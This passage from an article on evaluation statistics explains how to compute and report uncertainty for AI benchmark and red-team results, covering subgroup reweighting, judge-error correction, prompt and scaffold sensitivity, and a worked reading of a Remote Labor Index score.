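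Splitting a test into categories also leaves fewer goals and labels for each correction. If a category has 52 goals and the same true rate and judge errors as X, the margin on the observed rate is 13 points. With 20 labelled responses of each kind, the margin on the corrected rate is about 30 points. Pooling TPR and FPR across categories would narrow the intervals but repeat the mistake of applying X's error rates to Y.

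Even with perfect judging, attack success rates for two categories wouldn't be comparable. The requests in one may be harder to refuse than those in the other, and Chouldechova and colleagues note that evaluators have no principled way to match their difficulty. If both sets of requests came from real use, the rates would at least show which category's requests more often result in harm.

### What wider bounds can and cannot repair

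Wider bounds are appropriate when an evaluator can estimate how large an error might be. They can account for which goals were drawn from a defined population, which responses people labelled, or a plausible range for the judge's error rates. The judge's error rates also matter when a red team finds no failures. If the judge misses 24% of harmful responses, the upper bound on the attack success rate rises by about a third.

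Converting a single-attempt rate into a 50-attempt rate gives a range from 2% to 64%, which is correct but almost useless for comparing methods. If the evaluator kept the result of every attempt, they could make the rates comparable by recalculating both under one rule, with no need for a wider interval. Otherwise, they would have to run the test again.

Bounds also don't help when the prompts don't ask for anything harmful. The 160 prompts behind the 83% result were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one of them asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. For some categories, the original comparison reported success rates of 80% to 94% without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's policy. They found that one clearly violated it, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. If a model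 complied with all ten, the success rate would be 100%, although only one to eight of its responses would violate the policy.

Even a perfect judge of compliance would report 100%, and more prompts of the same kind would only narrow the interval around that figure. The evaluator has to replace the acceptable prompts and settle the borderline ones before the test, or describe the result as a rate of compliance rather than harm.

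## Deciding when to widen the bounds and writing the result

For the invented benchmark, 83.6% plus or minus 2.3 points is the right result for a claim about how often the model would correctly answer new, unrelated questions mixed in the same proportions as the benchmark. Any other claim may need a wider interval, a different score or more data. The table lists seven conditions to check before publishing.

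| Condition | How to detect it | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| The claim goes beyond the tested items | Write the claim out in full and look for new questions, new subjects or new kinds of task | The margin for new questions, allowing for related items. For new subjects, the margin from the spread of subject scores |
| Subgroups differ by more than noise | Compare the spread of subgroup scores with the spread chance would produce | Every subgroup's score, interval and number of items, next to the average |
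| Real use has a different mix | Compare the benchmark's proportions with usage records or a forecast | A score reweighted to the expected mix, with its own margin |
| A small subgroup decides the matter | Ask which subgroup's failure would change the decision, and count its items | That subgroup's small-sample interval, and more items if it is too wide to decide |
| There are few or no failures | Count them; below about ten, the ordinary formula is unreliable | An exact upper bound, with the number and kind of trials |
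| The judge makes mistakes | Have people label a random sample of responses from each system | A corrected rate whose margin includes the uncertainty from labelling |
| The score depends on the prompt or test software | Rerun some items with other reasonable wordings and other software | The variation across wordings, and a separate score for each named piece of software |

A standard chi-squared test checks the second condition. Let k be the number of correct answers in a subgroup, n its number of items and p the pooled score. The test statistic is the sum over subgroups of

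(k − np)² / ( np(1 − p) ).

If four subgroups had the same accuracy, this sum would average 3 and exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time. For the invented benchmark it is 81, so the subgroups clearly differ. If the items come in related clusters, the evaluator should divide the sum by the design effect before comparing it with 7.8.

When several conditions apply and their random errors are independent, the combined margin is the square root of the sum of the squared margins. Margins of 2 and 3 points therefore give √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6 points rather than 5. A consistent error, such as one from a judge that is too lenient, moves the score in one direction, so widening the interval equally on both sides would leave it centered on the wrong score.

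### When a narrow interval is right

The pooled interval is right for users who ask about the four subjects in the benchmark's proportions, however much the subgroups differ.

A narrow interval is also right when the claim concerns the tested questions themselves. Suppose a developer changes the software that serves the model and reruns the 1,000 items. The score falls from 83.6% to 80.6%, because 75 answers change from right to wrong and 45 from wrong to right. The separate intervals for new questions, 81.3% to 85.9% and 78.1% to 83.1%, overlap. But the questions were the same both times, so only the changed answers matter. The standard error of the difference is

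√( 120 − 30²/1,000 ) / 1,000 ≈ 0.011,

which gives a drop of 3.0 points plus or minus 2.1. A developer who used the wider intervals "to be safe" could miss a real fault.

### When real use has a different mix

Suppose a company expects 40% of its users' questions to come from group D and 20% from each of the other groups. The expected accuracy is then

0.4 × 40% + 0.2 × (90% + 80% + 60%) = 62%.

The variance of a weighted average is the sum of each subgroup's variance times the square of its weight:

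SE² = 0.4² × 0.012 + 0.2² × (0.00015 + 0.00053 + 0.003) ≈ 0.0021.

The standard error is 4.5 points, so the result changes from 83.6% plus or minus 2.3 to 62% plus or minus 9. Group D accounts for 93% of the variance but has only 20 items, so the evaluator should check the normal approximation. Combining the four Wilson intervals with the same weights gives 54% to 71%, almost the same as the 53% to 71% from the normal approximation.

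Widening the original interval could not have produced this result. An interval centred on 83.6% would need a margin of more than 20 points to reach 62%, and readers would still take 84% as the best guess.

The calculation also shows where to add questions. Adding 56 to group D would bring the margin down to about 5 points if the group's score stayed near 40%, while adding 1,000 to group A would hardly change it.

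The company may not know its mix exactly. If group D's share could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, with the rest split equally, the estimate ranges from 66% down to 58%. Including the sampling error at each end widens the range to between 47% and 73%. Even this wider range assumes that users' questions within each subject resemble the benchmark's. If the company's group D questions are harder than the 20 tested ones, the company can't detect that by changing the weights.

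### Prompts and test software

A score also depends on details unrelated to what a question asks. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026) altered the prompts of common benchmarks in ways that should not change the correct answer, by adding typos, stray quotation marks or extra context, or by paraphrasing the question. A language model judge and human annotators checked samples of the altered prompts, and 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the necessary information.

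The table shows how far scores fell, in percentage points, under the most damaging change of each kind. Each figure is an average over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Padding with symbols or blank lines | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
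| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are worst cases, so a typical change has a smaller effect, and newer models may be less sensitive. Romanou and colleagues also found that a single change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Some of that reordering is probably noise, because models with similar scores can swap places when an evaluator reruns the test. The experiment used one run per condition, so it can't separate noise from the effect of the change.

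For agents, the test software often affects scores more than the wording of the prompt does. A scaffold is the program that gives a model its tools and instructions and carries out its actions. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. An open-weight OpenAI model scored between 74% and 80% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond across different prompts and temperatures, a spread within the noise for a test of that size. Faults in the service that hosts a model can also lower its score. In Epoch AI's comparison of hosts, a request that still failed after three retries counted as a wrong answer.

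How to report such effects depends on whether anyone will choose the setting. Users will phrase questions in many ways, so the evaluator can treat wordings as a random sample. Suppose equally reasonable wordings of the invented benchmark's prompt gave scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, beyond the noise between runs. The margin for new questions would then rise from 2.3 points to

1.96 × √(1.17² + 2²) ≈ 4.5 points

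if the evaluator used one wording, or to 2.9 points for an average over five.

A company chooses its scaffold, however, so it needs the score for that scaffold rather than an average across several. Typos nearly always lower the score, so an evaluator whose users type carelessly should test on questions with typos and report that score separately.

### A full report of the invented benchmark

Suppose the evaluator also tried four other wordings on all 1,000 items, and experts checked a random sample of 100 verdicts. A complete report could then read:

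> In the expected use, with 40% of questions from subject D and 20% from each of subjects A, B and C, the model would answer about 62% correctly (95% interval 53% to 71%). Most of this uncertainty comes from having only 20 questions for D. On the benchmark's own mix, the model answered 836 of 1,000 questions correctly, or 83.6%. The 95% interval for new, unrelated questions in that mix is 81.3% to 85.9%. The scores by subject, with 95% intervals, were 90% for A (87% to 92%, 600 questions), 80% for B (75% to 84%, 300 questions), 60% for C (49% to 70%, 80 questions) and 40% for D (22% to 61%, 20 questions). The evaluator chose these subjects and named D as the main concern before the test. A second run also scored 83.6%, with a different result on 12% of questions. Four other prompt wordings scored between 82.7% and 84.5%, about as much variation as repeated runs would produce. Experts found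 no mistakes in 100 randomly chosen verdicts from the judge, which puts the 95% upper bound on its error rate at 3%. All results are for one model version, without tools, at the temperature and with the software listed in the appendix. Four subjects are too few to predict accuracy in others.

The reweighted score comes first because the company's decision depends on it. A developer with no specific use in mind would put 83.6% first and leave out the 62%, but would still publish the four subject scores so that readers could apply their own weights. A one-line version could be "83.6% (81 to 86) on the benchmark's mix, 62% (53 to 71) on the expected mix".

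With judge error bounded at 3%, marking mistakes could shift the pooled score by up to 3 points, which is more than the sampling margin. Checking more verdicts would be an easy improvement, particularly in group D, where two wrong verdicts in the same direction would change its score by 10 points.

### Claude Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index

A current result shows how much of this an outsider can reconstruct. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 240 freelance projects, such as product designs, animations and data analyses, that professionals had already completed. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*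 (November 2026) lists success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Claude Fable 5.1.

The table gives no interval or project count. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the official leaderboard, describes a private scoring set of 230 projects and states that its main metric has no confidence interval. But the scores of 17.9% and 20.8% do not match any whole number of projects out of 230. All four scores match whole numbers out of 240, and 41.3% would be 99 projects. If the projects are independent, the 95% Wilson interval for the score on similar projects is 35% to 48%. Using 95 out of 230 instead would barely change the interval.

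The lead over Claude Opus 5.5 is 48 projects, or 20 points. Both models attempted the same projects, so the margin of error on the lead depends on how many projects they both completed, which the table does not show. It is at most 9.7 points, the value if they completed none of the same projects. The lead is therefore much too large to be explained by which projects the benchmark happened to include. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by a single project, which is no evidence that either is better.

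Projects of the same kind may succeed or fail together. The 240 projects fall into 23 of the 64 categories that the freelance platform Upwork uses, or about 10 per category. If the correlation within categories were 0.1, the margin would grow from 6.2 points to 8.7, and if it were 0.2, the margin would grow to 10.6. Both correlations are assumptions, and estimating the real one would require the results by category. Uneven category sizes would make the margin somewhat larger.

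Several other quantities can't be computed from the published table:

- The score in any one category is missing. A company that mostly buys architectural drawings therefore can't reweight 41.3% to its own needs. The successes of the 2025 agents were mainly in audio, images, writing and data retrieval, so the differences could be large.
- The share of the projects' total value is also missing. In 2025, the leading agent completed 2.5% of projects but only 1.2% of their value.
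- Without repeated attempts, nobody can tell how much the score would change if the model tried the same 240 projects again.
- Nothing in the table allows a correction for judge error. In 2025, evaluators agreed on 94.4% of verdicts, but two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree almost as often. Agreement at a success rate near 41% is a much harder test.

Automated judges would not solve the last problem, because a judge that agrees with people on earlier models can be too lenient on newer ones. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a judge tuned to match human verdicts on earlier models, where both put the success rate at about 3%. For the newer GPT-5.5, the judge put it at 17.9% and people put it at 6.25%. Even if the judge accepted every real success, it also accepted at least 12% of the failed projects, four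 times the highest that rate could have been on the earlier models.

The change since 2025 also reflects both better models and better test conditions. In 2025, GPT-5 scored 1.7% with one scaffold and 0.8% with another. By the time Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, the Center for AI Safety had added a second agent to criticise the first agent's work and had raised the spending limit for that model to $150 per project, from $30 under the original rules. The rise to 41.3% is far larger than sampling noise, but the published scores don't show how much of it would remain under identical conditions.

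Missing results need another kind of bound. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, gave an earlier score of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, based on 35 successes in 218 projects. US export controls had interrupted the test, leaving 22 of the 240 projects without results. The full score would have been 14.6% if those 22 had all failed and 23.8% if they had all succeeded. These bounds require no assumption about why the projects were missing.

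No interval around the 41.3% score covers remote work in general. The benchmark leaves out work that involves talking to clients or working in a team, which may be harder for AI. It also leaves out content writing, because models could already do many of those projects. These exclusions could bias the score in either direction. If the covered categories made up half of all remote work, the overall rate could be anywhere from 21% to 71%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff, and none met the standard expected of an employee, which suggests caution about other kinds of work.

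A fair summary would be "Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of 240 freelance projects to an acceptable standard. The 95% interval for its success rate on similar projects is about 35% to 48%, or somewhat wider if projects in the same category tend to succeed or fail together. No results by category are available."

### What evaluators publish and what guidance asks for

The missing interval is typical, since only 16% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Subgroups are a related weakness, because about 61% of the papers defined the ability they tested as a combination of several, which Bean and colleagues recommend measuring separately. The papers date from 2018 to 2024, so practice may have improved since.

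Error bars have become more common in AI companies' charts, but readers often can't interpret them. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo describes a Scale AI leaderboard that labelled its bars only as a "range". Anthropic explained that it had computed its bars by resampling within problems, but didn't say whether they were standard errors or confidence intervals. METR was the only organisation Arawjo found that drew 95% intervals and labelled them.

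Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes NIST's draft advice on automated benchmarks, which separates variation in the model's answers from variation in the choice of items. The draft also warns that the analysis may miss the effects of prompt format and test environment, and encourages evaluators to publish results for individual items as well as averages.

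The Princeton researchers, based on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, also ask evaluators to run each task several times, vary the wording and conditions, and report the worst outcomes along with the average. Two agents with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter to a user. One may always fail the same tasks, which a company can then route to people, while the other fails unpredictably.

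*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network of government institutes (also known as NAAIMES), recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. Its example is 83 correct answers out of 100, with an interval of 74% to 89%. It also recommends stating the intended use, the model's settings, how people checked automated judges, and any conflict of interest.

The guide is less reliable on comparing models. It suggests that when the intervals for scores of 83 and 87 overlap, there may be no reason to think either model is better. This is right for those scores, but requiring that intervals not overlap is generally too strict a test for a difference. Arawjo notes that two 95% intervals that only just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006. An interval for the difference between the scores is a better basis for comparison.

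Red-team reports need some extra fields. Kaur proposes a template with 22, to be completed for each harm category. Most readers could interpret a result from these:

- the harm category, and the kind of attacker it represents
- the attack procedure, and whether one trial is a prompt or a whole campaign
- the exact numbers of trials and failures, counted in the same unit
- the number of responses sampled per prompt
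- the exact 95% upper bound, and a second bound that allows for related prompts
- how often the same procedure succeeds against a model known to be unsafe, and against an acceptable one
- the claim that the result supports

The template has no field for the judge's error rates, so evaluators should add one. Developers are far from meeting even the basic requirements. In nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

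Evaluators can report most of these fields without revealing anything dangerous. The AAIMES guide advises them to withhold attack methods and hazardous test questions from the public, but to describe how they built and checked the test.

### Objections to wider bounds

A wide interval is still useful if it is narrow enough for the decision. An interval of 4% to 99% for an untested subject is too wide to help a buyer, and "not tested" would be clearer. An interval of 53% to 71% is enough to reject the model if the company needs 80% accuracy, but it leaves the question open if the company needs 55%. Another 56 questions for group D would settle that question if the scores stayed the same, because the interval would then run from 57% to 67%. Reporting 81.3% to 85.9% instead of 53% to 71% would have led the company to buy the model in both cases.

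More seriously, wide bounds can become an excuse for ignoring a risk. Suppose a red team finds one failure in 50 independent prompts, and the highest acceptable failure rate is 1%. The 95% interval runs from 0.05% to 10.6%, so the true rate could be below or above the limit. A developer could then dismiss the risk by arguing, correctly, that nobody has shown the rate to be above 1%.

The outcome here depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a regulator restricts a model only when the lower bound on its failure rate exceeds 1%, a developer benefits from running small tests, because their lower bounds rarely get that high. If release requires an upper bound below 1%, the developer has a reason to test more. The second rule can delay a safe model, so its strictness should depend on how much harm a failure would do. If the harm would be minor, delaying release may be worse than accepting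 the risk. Under either rule, the regulator should set the requirement before seeing the results, so that neither side can choose whichever bound favors it.

The last objection is that readers can quote subgroup scores selectively. A critic can cite only group D's 40%, and an advertiser can cite only group A's 90%. Naming the important subgroups in advance limits this, as does adjusting the interval for any score that someone singles out.

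Whoever chooses an average also chooses its weights, so withholding subgroup scores wouldn't prevent selective reporting. The same answers give 83.6% on the benchmark's mix, 67.5% with equal weights and 62% on the company's mix. A reader who sees only one of these figures can't tell how much the others differ. Publishing the subgroup scores and item counts lets anyone recalculate the average with other weights, and makes it easier to catch someone who quotes only the most convenient figure.
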